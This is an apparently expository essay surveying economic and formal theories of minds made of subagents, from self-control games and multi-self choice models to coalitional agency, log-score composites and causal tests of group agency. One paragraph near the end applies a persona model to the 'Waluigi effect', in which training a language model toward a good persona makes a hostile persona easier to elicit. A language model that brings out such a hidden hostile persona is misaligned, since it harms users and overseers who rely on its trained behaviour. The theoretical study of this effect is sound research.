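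In 2006 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine modeled a person's decisions as a game between a patient long-run self and a series of impulsive short-run selves. In each period, the long-run self can give up some utility to change what the short-run self wants, and the short-run self then acts. The more tempting the option that the short-run self passes up, the more utility the long-run self loses.

Suppose a woman can have 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow, and resisting the 100 is as unpleasant to her as losing a fifth of it. Waiting is then worth 110 − 20 = 90, so she takes the 100. But if she can commit today to either 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 in 31, she has no immediate money to resist, so she chooses the 110. Her preference reverses even though her long-run self hardly discounts the future.

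Fudenberg and Levine also wanted to explain why, in experiments, people gave in to temptation more often while they were busy with a demanding mental task. This would happen if the task and the temptation draw on the same willpower, and each extra bit of willpower is harder to exert than the last. This increasing difficulty has an odd consequence. Suppose a diner is choosing a dessert, and the effort of resisting is the square of the immediate pleasure given up.

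| | Long-run value | Immediate pleasure | Net value without large cake on offer | Net value with large cake on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 10 | 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| Small cake | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Large cake | 0 | 3 | | 0 |

A diner chooses fruit over a small cake, but switches to the small cake when the waiter adds a large one to the menu. No single ranking of desserts explains this, yet a single maximiser who loses utility by exercising self-control would make the same choices. Fudenberg and Levine showed that their game between two selves reduces in general to this kind of maximisation problem. The two selves make the model easier to understand, but its predictions don't require two agents.

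### Why evolution might produce inner conflict

If these theories are right, people waste much effort managing themselves, and it is puzzling that natural selection has not replaced such brains with ones that simply work out the best action. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) examined this puzzle by analysing decision-making structures mathematically. They found that, under natural physiological limits, the structure that best serves a system's single purpose can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another.

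Limited computing power can have this effect. Suppose an animal must walk either to food or to water, and no unit in its brain can combine more than two signals. One unit multiplies hunger by the nearness of food, another multiplies thirst by the nearness of water, and a third compares the results. If hunger is 6, the nearness of food 3, thirst 4 and the nearness of water 5, food scores 18 and water 20, so the animal walks to the water. The first unit only promotes eating and the second only promotes drinking. Neither accounts for the animal's overall needs, but the three units together make the right choice, which no single unit could do. The conflict is mild because neither of the first two units inflates its result.

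Livnat and Pippenger conclude that conflict can arise inside a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective as a whole. Conflict between two parts of a brain, or between two groups of ants in a colony, therefore does not prove that evolution favoured the parts at the expense of the whole.

Their result shows that such a mind is possible, which removes one objection to divided minds, but it doesn't establish that the human brain is divided in this way or that any particular conflict, such as a smoker's, benefits the smoker. It also depends on limits to the brain's computation, because a brain without them could choose the best action directly. The essay *Fruit of Preterition* proposes instead that conflict persists because selection is too noisy to remove small misalignments between parts. On that view, the conflict usually harms the individual slightly, although the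 variation it provides may help later generations adapt.

### How many selves it takes to explain anything

A theorist who is free to add a self for every puzzling choice can explain any behaviour. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, made this worry precise. They imagined an observer who knows what someone would choose from every possible menu. A single ranking explains all the choices exactly when they satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that whatever the person chooses from a menu, they also choose from any smaller menu that still contains it. The diner who switched to the small cake violates this condition, because she refused that cake when the only other option was fruit.

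If one ranking isn't enough, the observer can use several and suppose that a different one is in charge for different menus. Kalai and colleagues ask for the smallest number that works. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a customer chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs. Two rankings are enough:

- The steak lover ranks steak first, then chicken, then frogs' legs.
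- The frog lover ranks frogs' legs first, then chicken, then steak.

The frog lover is in charge when there are no frogs' legs and settles for chicken, and the steak lover takes over when they are on the menu. This explanation is absurd, but it fits, and the same two selves fit all 16 possible patterns of choice in which the customer doesn't order chicken from the full menu. Whenever she orders chicken from a smaller menu, the lover of the missing dish would settle for it.

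The same method works with any number of dishes. The observer sets aside one dish that the customer doesn't order from the full menu, then creates a self for each remaining dish. Each self ranks its own dish first and the set-aside dish second. With N dishes, N − 1 selves are therefore enough to explain any pattern of choices. Kalai and colleagues also proved that as N grows, the proportion of patterns that fewer selves can explain approaches zero.

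This second result makes a small number of selves informative. Two selves allow at most two orders from any menu, each self's favourite, so on a menu of 20 dishes they rule out at least 18. It is therefore remarkable if two selves can account for a customer's choices from thousands of menus, but an account that needs 19 selves explains nothing.

However, the smallest number of rankings that explains a person's choices can be much larger than the number of motives behind them. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake probably likes cake and doesn't want to look greedy, but with 100 slices of different sizes, explaining their choices takes seven rankings. With 100 candidates, it takes more than 40 rankings to explain the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate from left to right, although a balance between two opposite pulls would explain the habit better.

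The number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices can also be lower than the number of selves the person seems to have. Suppose a man does the most moral thing available if it reaches a certain standard of morality, and otherwise does whatever benefits him most. One ranking explains his choices, although he seems to have two selves. It puts the acts that meet the standard first, ordered by morality, and the rest below them, ordered by benefit to him.

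In these examples, one self decides alone. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, considered minds in which all the selves contribute to every decision. If the mind simply added up fixed utilities, the total would be one utility function and extra selves would explain nothing new. In the models they study, the way the selves combine can depend on the menu. For instance, each self might have influence in proportion to the gap between its best and worst options:

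| | Fruit | Cake | Boiled cabbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health self | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pleasure self | 0 | 2 | −3 |

If the choice is between fruit and cake, the gaps are 3 and 2. Fruit scores 3 × 3 = 9 and cake scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the person eats fruit. Adding cabbage to the menu widens the pleasure self's gap to 5. Cake now scores 10, fruit still scores 9, and cabbage scores −6, so the person switches from fruit to cake.

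Ambrus and Rozen proved that fixing the exact rule for combining selves typically doesn't make a multi-self theory testable unless the theory also limits the number of selves. The set of behaviours that a model can explain grows with the number of selves, and they relate that number to how often a person's choices violate the independence condition. In an earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, they showed that under one further assumption, at most five selves ("reasons") are generally enough to explain each inconsistent choice ("mistake"). Ten inconsistent choices would therefore need no more than about 50 selves.

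Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about how many selves there are. This is easy to get for a family, because researchers can count its members, but hard for a mind. The same difficulty applies to Wentworth's proposal that a person resembles a veto committee.

Specifying when each self is in charge also restricts a theory. The planner-doer model may have 61 agents, but the date determines which doer acts, and all the doers want the same kind of thing. Even so, an observer who could assume any amount of guilt in any year could explain almost any pattern of spending. The model becomes testable when it limits guilt, for instance by predicting that a person will spend less after closing a credit account, even if their income and tastes stay the same.

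### Agents or competing processes

Interfering with a mind may provide evidence that it has separate parts. *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* reports that when experimenters interfere with controlled, deliberate thinking, people lean towards options that are immediately gratifying but less rewarding. This suggests that deliberation and impulse are at least partly separate, but it doesn't show that either is an agent.

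One argument that the parts are agents is that they seem to have their own needs and information. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models the brain as an organisation whose systems compete for limited resources. Each system has private information about how much it needs for its task, so a coordinator has to arbitrate between their demands, as a head office does between departments.

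Dennett goes further and treats single neurons as "micro-agents". In remarks reproduced in *Dennett on the selfish neuron etc*, he points out that if someone wears a blindfold for eight weeks, the visual cortex begins to adapt to Braille and touch. These cells take on new work when they lose their input, whereas an ordinary machine part would sit idle. If neurons behave this way, an observer may predict more by asking what they are trying to obtain than by asking only what they were built to do.

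The opposing argument is that a simple process can produce the same conflict. *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* represents impulse as a rigid policy of consuming now and deliberation as a flexible policy that adapts to the environment. A rigid policy needs no beliefs or plans. Ainslie's theory sounds most like a parliament of selves, but he says it requires neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012), he also grants that we experience ourselves as basically unitary. Dividing the mind may also only postpone the problem. One reader of *Why Subagents?* remarked that if the intentional stance fails for the whole person and we apply it to the parts instead, we may have to divide those parts into further agents, and so on without end.

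Both arguments may be right about different parts. Suppose a smoker bans cigarettes from his house. If his craving merely gets stronger whenever he sees a packet, it can be explained well enough as a process. If he also starts finding excellent reasons to visit the one friend who smokes, and finds other reasons when that friend quits, it is useful to treat the craving as an agent with a goal. Thaler and Shefrin's doers only spend whatever they can reach. The planner has a much better claim to be an agent, because it has to foresee what the doers will do and design rules to stop them. But if the planner is the only part that qualifies, the person is a single agent with a self-control problem rather than a composite agent.

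## Theories of agents built from agents

Vetoes, markets, contracts, weighted sums and votes are all ways to combine a set of members into one agent. Those members can themselves be composites. A sales department, for example, is a member of a firm and consists of people, each of whom may consist of a planner and several doers. A few researchers have therefore looked for a theory that describes every level in the same way.

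### What a theory of hierarchical agency needs

Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, a 2024 conversation with the AI system Claude, set three requirements for such a theory:

- It uses the same kind of object at every level.
- It is expressive enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels.
- Its objects are agents, so they represent aims in some way.

A theory that uses one kind of object throughout is called scale-free because it holds at every level, whether applied to a firm, a department or an employee.

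Ordinary game theory is not scale-free in this sense. It starts with players who have preferences and choose strategies, and its usual result is an equilibrium, a list of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. A list of strategies has no preferences, so it can't be a player in another game. An analyst can treat France and Germany as players, but then has to assume what each country wants instead of deriving it from what its citizens want. In AXRP episode 32 (2024), Kulveit told Filan that game theory works well for agents on the same level, but that nothing comparable exists for the relation between a whole and its parts.

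Voting theory does connect two levels, but the members' votes typically produce a decision or, in Kulveit's example, a contract, and neither is an agent. Exceptions include Arrow's rules, which turn the members' rankings into a group ranking, and Harsanyi's theorem, which turns their utility functions into another utility function that could then be one term in a larger sum. These models describe only how the members shape the group, not how the group acts on its members.

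Kulveit wants to be able to describe a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal, a country that wants its citizens to be more patriotic, and a composite that gains agency at its members' expense, as a cult does. He also wants to eventually define what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts.

According to Kulveit, markets come closest, because traders determine prices, which in turn determine which traders prosper. But traders in the standard models can only buy and sell, whereas the members of a firm also advise each other and make private deals. A market may also ruin a member that reasons slowly, even if the composite agent would have needed it later.

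Theories of composite agents also need to explain why composites treat their members well. Kulveit suspects that states and companies do so largely because they need people's work, and he expects countries that live on oil or diamonds to be less democratic on average. Filan pointed out that Norway has a lot of oil and Australia has enormous mines, yet both are democracies. Kulveit answered that countries that had decent institutions before the wealth arrived may keep them. He worries that companies will lose their reason to treat people well as they move more of their thinking to AI systems.

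He also asks whether a settlement between members would survive if they became smarter. A chess position that is a likely win for White between beginners may be a likely draw between masters. Similarly, the balance between a person's desires may depend on how far ahead each desire can plan.

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (2020) describe an agent by the options it has, the options its environment has, and the result of each combination. A subagent is, roughly, an agent that controls part of what the larger agent controls and treats the rest as its environment. For example, a sales department treats the finance department's decisions as part of its environment. Kulveit likes this approach but says it represents actions better than beliefs or goals.

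A reader of Kulveit's post sketched a definition that involves goals and applies to any set of agents. A choice counts as intended if some combination of beliefs and a utility function would make it the single best option. Suppose two people can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each toss may be intended, since a person who wants the coins to match but suspects that the other will counter any definite choice does best to toss. But the pair can't have intended both tosses, because someone who controlled both coins could do at least as well by picking the best of the four results. The two people are then agents, but they don't form a composite agent. If both choose heads, the pair may count as an agent too.

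This definition is the same at both levels, as Kulveit wants. It is also very lenient, because two strangers who both happen to choose heads would satisfy it. A stricter version would have to consider how the pair behaves when circumstances change.

### Bargaining over procedures

In 2025, Richard Ngo, who had criticised the weighted sum as a way for Alice and Bob to merge, outlined a theory he calls coalitional agency. In this theory, an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete with each other, and each subagent consists of further subagents. Coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, as an alliance divides into countries and a country into provinces. Ngo avoids the word "hierarchical" because a theory with three layers that do different jobs would be hierarchical without being scale-free.

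One of Ngo's two lines of reasoning starts with expected utility maximisers that want to form a coalition. They would normally use bargaining theory to choose an outcome. This works for a single decision, but members who will face thousands would have to agree in advance on what to do in every possible situation, and nobody can list them all. Agreeing on a procedure is easier. For example, two founders of a firm could decide that one will handle products and the other money, without knowing what the products will be. Ngo's other examples include voting between two options, letting a random member decide, and letting one member choose who decides.

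Ngo adds that the procedure should be what economists call incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. Dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose has this property, unlike taking a weighted sum.

The drawback is that a procedure may have no beliefs or goals. The firm with two founders may launch a product because one founder believes in it, then not fund it because the other doesn't, so an observer couldn't say what the firm believes about the product.

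Ngo's other line of reasoning starts with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent constantly predicts what it will observe. If an observation contradicts a prediction, the agent can either revise the prediction or act to make it true. For example, someone who firmly expects to be wearing a jacket outdoors will go back for it when he notices that he isn't. In this theory, a goal is a belief so rigid that acting on the world is easier than giving it up. Beliefs and goals are therefore the same kind of thing, which is also why Kulveit finds the theory promising.

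Within such an agent, Ngo defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. A strict standard of consistency gives small clusters, such as everything a person believes and wants about one object, and a looser standard gives large ones, such as an entire ideology. Ngo thinks active inference lacks a way to describe goals that compete strategically inside one agent. It averages the predictions of clusters that disagree, giving more weight to the more confident ones, which encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose one part thinks a task has a 0.6 chance of taking all night, another thinks 0.2, and the agent takes the average. The first part can move the average from 0.4 to its own 0.6 by claiming to be certain. If the second then claims that the chance is zero, the average becomes 0.5.

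Ngo would replace averaging with an internal prediction market. A part that puts the chance of the task taking all night at 0.6 will pay anything under 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. Pushing the price higher would lose it money on average. But this argument assumes that traders care only about their winnings, as the agents in Baum's Hayek Machine did. A part that wants to keep working may accept a small loss to keep the price down, if that would persuade the rest of the agent to stay at the desk.

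Ngo proposes auctions for choosing actions. A trader can profit from predicting one detail of a plan, but carrying out a plan requires control over everything it involves. The plan fails if one part opens the laptop while another turns off the light. So each part bids for the right to carry out its whole plan and collect the reward. A part that expects a reward of 10 will not bid more than 10, so it has no reason to exaggerate its plan's value. In a similar scheme by Caspar Oesterheld and others, discussed on AXRP, every bidder also receives an allowance, so that a part can try again after a long run of bad luck.

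Values are harder because no later event shows which of them were right, so a market couldn't settle bets on them. Ngo therefore suggests random ballots, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the result is a lottery rather than a ranking. The agent can then judge a plan by how closely the plan's likely results match that lottery.

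According to Ngo, random ballots also encourage compromise. Suppose the part of a person that wants to work and the part that wants to sleep each have half the votes. Each gets utility 1 if its wish wins and 0 if the other's does, so each expects 0.5. If half an hour's work followed by bed is worth 0.7 to each, both gain if they both vote for it.

But once the sleepy part has switched, the other part can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 by secretly voting for work after all. Each part does better by voting for its own wish, whatever the other does, so random ballots reward honesty but give neither part a private reason to compromise. The compromise therefore needs an enforceable deal. Ngo notes that if members can make deals, they have a reason to start from extreme positions to win more concessions.

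Ngo hypothesises that expected utility maximisers who bargained ideally over procedures would, in many cases, settle on something like this combination of markets, auctions and ballots. The market prices would then be the composite's beliefs and the ballot results its goals, so an observer could again describe it as an agent.

The hypothesis is unproved, and Ngo calls the work vague and tentative. He supports it with Critch's result that members with different beliefs should in effect bet their influence on their predictions. That result makes a market look natural, but Critch's members agree on a complete plan in advance and know each other's beliefs. His theorem therefore doesn't show what members would choose when they can neither foresee every situation nor trust each other. Ngo has since supervised work on related problems, including a project that treats a person's past, present and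 future selves as players whose interests only partly align.

### Whether every agent is a coalition

Cole Wyeth, another researcher in agent foundations, objected that many agents have no subagents. A simple chess program searches through moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula, and nothing inside it negotiates. He also mentioned a program that approximates AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The program keeps its beliefs and its goal entirely separate, and still learns various games from scratch. Besides, if every agent consisted of agents, the division into subagents would never end.

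Ngo answered that it does end, in subagents whose tasks are so simple that they need no new concepts. A subagent that picks up a cup plans about a second ahead. Its utility might be 1 for picking up the cup, 0 for not picking it up and −10 for knocking it over. For a task this simple, there is little difference between following a habit and maximising utility.

This stops the regress, but it is hard to reconcile with another of Ngo's suggestions, reported in *Notes on Compositional Agency*, that a part counts as a subagent only if it is aware of its situation and responds strategically to the wider world. A cup-grasper with a horizon of one second would hardly qualify. The notes also describe an alternative, attributed to the biologist Michael Levin, in which agency has no sharp boundary and each system consists of parts slightly less agentic than itself. On that view the regress is harmless,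 but calling something a subagent conveys little about it.

Ngo's claim is about agents that must cope with a complicated world. One part of a person may invent a clever, convoluted plan that another part recognises as the kind that fails, even though it can't find a mistake in it. Ngo thinks an agent is safer if the doubting part has a say even when it can't express its doubt in the planner's terms. The chess program Stockfish can ignore such doubts because it has calculated so many continuations. Ngo says that with enough computing power, coalitional agents and agents like AIXI would behave alike, but people and firms are nowhere near that point.

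Wyeth argued that when a coalition works well, close cooperation turns its members into mere parts. A kidney, for example, looks less like an agent than a single cell does. Wyeth's best example is the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms that can't survive alone. Some form the float, and others form the stinging tentacles, the digestive system or the reproductive system. From a distance, one can predict the colony's behavior well by treating it as a single animal that drifts and catches prey.

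He also rejected the idea that animals have many cells because a coalition is more robust. A cell with ten times the diameter has a hundred times the surface but a thousand times the volume, so it can't take in food and get rid of waste fast enough. Ngo didn't respond to the biological examples because he thought the two of them had intuitions too different to resolve the disagreement in writing.

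The man o' war shows that a composite can become so unified that describing its members doesn't improve predictions, but it doesn't show that every successful composite ends up this way. Its organisms live or die together, whereas an employee can resign from a company. Livnat and Pippenger's finding that the best brain for a single purpose can contain conflicting parts also counts against a general rule, although Wyeth could call those parts components too.

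His third objection was that members who bargain in the way Garrabrant describes could pick a leader at random, and from then on the composite would just maximise the leader's utility. Ngo replied that picking a leader at random is very inefficient. This is true if the members have diminishing returns. For example, if Alice and Bob each get utility equal to the square root of their share of a cake, an equal split gives each 0.71, while a random leader who takes everything gives each 0.5 on average. If utility is linear in cake, both methods give 0.5, so Ngo's reply fails.

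Ngo accepted that coalitions can collapse, as democracies can become dictatorships, but said that countries which remain democratic tend to overtake the others. Another participant answered that democracies have been dominant only since the eighteenth century, a short time on which to base a general theory.

Wyeth later doubted that Bayesianism, in which an agent learns by updating its probabilities, is a complete theory of intelligence, but he was still not convinced that coalitions are the right replacement. Another reader thought composites needed no special theory, because a single agent can work out what a coalition would decide and then do it, behaving like a composite without having members.

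It is also uncertain whether one theory can fit agents of every size. A reader of Ngo's proposal suggested that agents plan about as far ahead as their competitors allow. A company can make a ten-year investment if no rival could bankrupt it within ten years. Ants in a colony cooperate because they survive or die together. If so, the same principle would produce different behaviour at each level.

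*Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too poorly to share complex values, so the only aim that everyone can assume the others share is to keep the group going. The Japanese builder Kongō Gumi lasted almost 1,500 years, but it was a small family business for most of that time, so it could have had richer aims. The conjecture is speculative, and many large organisations fail to preserve themselves. If it is right, a country's goals differ from a person's in kind as well as in content.

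### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) develops a mathematical theory in which members and composites are the same kind of object. Each agent is a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes. As in active inference, an agent favours what it predicts, so one that likes cats gives a high probability to finding itself stroking a cat. An agent's utility from an outcome is its log score, the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Log scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

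The composite's distribution is the weighted geometric mean of its members' distributions, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(o) = P_1(o)^β_1 × P_2(o)^β_2 × … × P_n(o)^β_n / Z,

where β_1, …, β_n are weights that add up to 1 and Z does the rescaling. Dietrich combined beliefs in the same way. The logarithm of this product is a weighted sum of the members' log scores plus a constant, so the composite's utility function has the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires.

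To find out whether a member gains by joining, Lee and colleagues compare its expected log score in two cases. In one, the outcome comes from the composite's distribution P, and in the other, from the member's own distribution P_i. The difference is the welfare gap:

Δ_i = E_P[log P_i] − E_{P_i}[log P_i] = H(P_i) − H(P) − KL(P‖P_i).

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a distribution is. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the composite's distribution is from the member's and is never negative. The member gains if the gap is positive.

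Suppose Alice and Bob both usually want to spend their holidays in a city. Alice sometimes wants to go to the beach and almost never to the mountains, and for Bob it is the other way round.

| | Beach | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.699 |
| Bob | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.699 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.953 |
| Ordinary average | 0.1505 | 0.1505 | 0.699 |

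For the beach, the geometric mean is the square root of 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0173. It is the same for the mountains and 0.699 for the city. Dividing each mean by their sum, 0.734, gives the third row.

Alice's natural-log scores are −1.20 for the beach, −6.91 for the mountains and −0.36 for the city. Her expected score rises from −0.62 on her own to −0.53 in the composite, because the much greater chance of the city outweighs the small extra risk of the mountains. Bob's expected score rises by the same amount.

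Each of them nearly has a veto. Bob's 0.001 for the beach nearly rules it out, and a probability of zero would rule it out completely. An ordinary average has no such effect. It would leave a 15 per cent chance of the mountains, and Alice's expected score would fall to −1.47.

Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary average of the members' distributions can never make one member better off without making another worse off. This is because an average of different distributions is more uncertain than its members are on average, and each member's distance from it makes that member still worse off. The researchers compare averaging to picking a member at random to act as dictator, which is what a random ballot does. By this measure, Ngo's proposal to choose values by random ballot can't benefit every voter unless the voters first agree to change their votes.

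With only two outcomes, the geometric mean fails too. Suppose Alice gives the city a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.8, with the beach as the only alternative. The composite gives the city 0.71. Both prefer the city, so Alice gains 0.04 because 0.71 is higher than her own probability, and Bob loses 0.12 because it is lower than his. If they had different favourites, both would lose, because each would get less of what they like best. No choice of weights avoids the problem, because the composite's probability lies strictly between those of two members who disagree.

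With three or more outcomes, the members can all gain, however many there are and whatever their weights, as long as no member has all the weight. In the proof, as in the holiday example, all the members share a favourite outcome, and each has a second choice that the others nearly rule out. The composite drops the second choices and concentrates on the favourite.

Some members can't be reconciled, whatever the weights. Suppose Alice gives the beach a probability of 0.98, Bob gives the mountains 0.98, and both give 0.01 to each of their other two options. Alice gains only if the composite gives the beach more than 0.98, and Bob gains only if it gives the mountains more than 0.98. Both can't happen, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

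When an agent gains from joining a coalition, its parts do not necessarily gain too. Suppose the original Alice, who gives the beach a probability of 0.3, consists of two equally weighted parts. One gives the beach 0.9, the mountains 0.001 and the city 0.099. The other gives the city 0.98 and nearly all the rest to the beach. Their geometric mean is Alice's distribution. When she joins Bob, their expected log scores are as follows.

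| | Acting alone | Inside Alice | Inside the composite with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part that prefers the beach | −0.33 | −1.66 | −2.37 |
| Part that prefers the city | −0.10 | −1.20 | −0.31 |

Lee and colleagues compare the composite with acting alone, and by that standard both parts lose although Alice gains. If the parts cannot leave Alice, comparing the last two columns is more natural. In that comparison, the part that prefers the city gains from the arrangement with Bob, and the part that prefers the beach loses.

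The theory is scale-free. Replacing a firm with its departments leaves a larger composite unchanged if the departments' distributions combine to the firm's and their weights add up to its weight. But Lee and colleagues prove that any agent can be divided into any number of distinct subagents, so finding such a division is no evidence that an agent has parts. For example, a 50/50 distribution over beach and city is the geometric mean of 90/10 and 10/90 distributions, and also of 60/40 and 40/60 ones. Requiring every part to gain excludes some divisions, including any into slightly altered copies of the whole, but it doesn't identify the real one.

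Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a language model to have a good trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. They treat the model as a composite of personas, including a benevolent "Luigi" and a hostile "Waluigi". If Luigi's weight rises while the model's overall behaviour stays close to what it was, and no other persona on Luigi's side loses weight, then Waluigi's weight must rise. The assumptions nearly guarantee this, since something has to cancel Luigi's extra influence. They also prove that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening Luigi alone, when both methods may change the model by the same small amount. Both results rely on approximations for small changes. Lee and colleagues warn that the personas are names for components of a probability model and may not correspond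 to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

### What the log score leaves out

The case for the log score is strongest for language models, the systems that the theory was designed for, because training maximises the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to its training text. It is much less clear that a rise in log score is good for a person, a department or a desire.

By this measure, a member gains only from a composite that is less uncertain than itself. In the formula for the welfare gap, H(P_i) must exceed H(P) for the member to gain, since the divergence can only reduce the gap. Alice's gain from joining Bob therefore looks suspicious, because she could improve more without him. If she went to the city every year, her log score would be −0.36, which is better than the −0.53 she gets with him.

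The comparison is therefore with an Alice who fails to maximise her own utility. If she also valued variety, and the entropy of the holiday plans were added to her score, her total would be −KL(P‖P_i). This is at most zero, which her own distribution already achieves, so no composite could improve on it. So if Alice acts in her own interest when she is alone, either she always goes to the city or she cannot gain from anything Bob offers.

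The result for the beach raises the same doubt. If 0.3 means that Alice wants a beach holiday three years in ten, the composite takes her there about once in 40 years. This is an improvement by the log score because she likes the city more.

A more basic problem is that people often expect what they don't want. Lee and colleagues start with a more general definition, in which each member has a utility function separate from its probabilities. Under that definition, everyone can gain even with two outcomes. Suppose Alice prefers the mountains but ends up at the beach nine times out of ten, and Bob prefers the beach but ends up in the mountains just as often. With equal weights, the composite chooses each destination half the time, so both get their preferred holiday five times as often. The impossibility for two outcomes therefore depends on treating what an agent expects as what it wants.

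The geometric mean also fails Ngo's test for coalitions, because it rewards dishonesty. If Alice claims her probability for the mountains is one in ten million instead of one in a thousand, the mountains practically disappear from the composite's plans, and her expected log score, measured by her true preferences, rises from −0.53 to −0.38.

The theory clearly meets one of Kulveit's requirements, that agents at every level be the same kind of object. Its agents have aims if a prediction can count as an aim. Its expressive power is limited because the members' distributions are fixed inputs. It can't describe a cult that changes what its members want, or a member that threatens to leave.

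Other work from 2026 starts from the group's relation to the world instead of a formula for combining members. Jørgensen and colleagues use causal models to ask when a group behaves as one agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a general theory of agency, requires separate evidence at the level of the collective. The collective must regenerate the constraints that hold it together, have its own standard of what keeps it viable, and sense and control things in ways that its parts' agency doesn't fully explain. A firm that replaces departing staff and cuts costs to avoid bankruptcy might meet this standard. Alice and Bob's joint holiday plan does not, even though both of them score better under it. The theory's measures are not yet validated, and the paper advises against combining them into a single score for agency.

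## When a single-agent description of a group is accurate

Someone who describes a firm as one agent expects to make the same predictions as they would from a detailed account of its staff. Jørgensen and colleagues turned this expectation into a mathematical test. They compare two causal models of the same events, one that includes every member and one that replaces them with a single agent. The single-agent description is accurate if both models make the same predictions when something changes. The test grew out of earlier attempts to measure whether a single system pursues a goal.

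### Goals in a single system

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a formal counterpart to Dennett's intentional stance. It describes a "device" by the rule that turns its inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device from its behaviour alone.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that a system's actual behavior can mislead. They defined an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may look as if it aims to stop the water, but it does not meet this definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

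In their example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three quarters of the time, that probability falls to 0.30, so a mouse that has learned about the ice will set off to the left.

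A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score. Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. For each possible success rate, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve it, then choose the behaviour that best predicts the mouse's moves. Here, that behaviour is going towards the cheese with 80 per cent probability. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50, compared with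 −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behavior is just as unlikely to happen by chance. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each, so a firm can outscore a mouse without being more single-minded.

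### Replacing several agents with one

None of these measures was designed for groups. Jørgensen and colleagues start from causal games, which are diagrams of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. Each of these variables has a mechanism, the rule that determines it. For example, a shop's prices are determined by its pricing policy, and its sales by how customers respond to prices. Mechanisms can also affect each other. If customers become more sensitive to price, the shop may adopt a different pricing policy.

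A mechanism is an agent, relative to a utility function and a notion of rationality, if it responds rationally to that utility function for every setting of the other mechanisms. The usual notion of rationality is best response, which means choosing a policy with the highest expected utility given all the other mechanisms.

Even a rock would meet this definition if given a constant utility function, so Jørgensen and colleagues require a non-trivial agent to behave differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

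The requirement excludes the rock, but not every empty description. For example, a shop's computer might copy a rival's pricing policy, whatever that policy is. The shop's behaviour would change whenever the rival's did, but a constant utility function would still fit it. An observer should therefore also check that the proposed utility function rules out some behaviour.

The observer needs two translations to compare a group with a single agent. The first turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, for instance by adding up the departments' purchases to get the firm's. The second turns changes to the detailed model's mechanisms into changes to the simple model's mechanisms, so a bonus for sales staff might become a greater weight on growth in the firm's utility function.

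The simple model is a valid causal abstraction if two procedures always lead to the same probabilities:

- Make a change in the detailed model, let the members react, and translate the result.
- Translate the change first, and let the single agent react to it.

The results must match when nothing changes and after every change that the translation covers. In a *strong* abstraction, every setting of the simple model's mechanisms must also result from some change to the detailed model.

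A group can share a goal and still not count as one agent. Suppose two friends have lost each other in town, and each can go to the café or the park. Meeting at the café is worth 1 to both, meeting in the park is worth 2, and missing each other is worth 0. A single agent controlling both friends would send them to the park. But if each expects the other at the café, neither gains by going to the park alone. Meeting at the café is therefore stable in the two-agent model but not in the single-agent model, so the friends are not one agent under best response.

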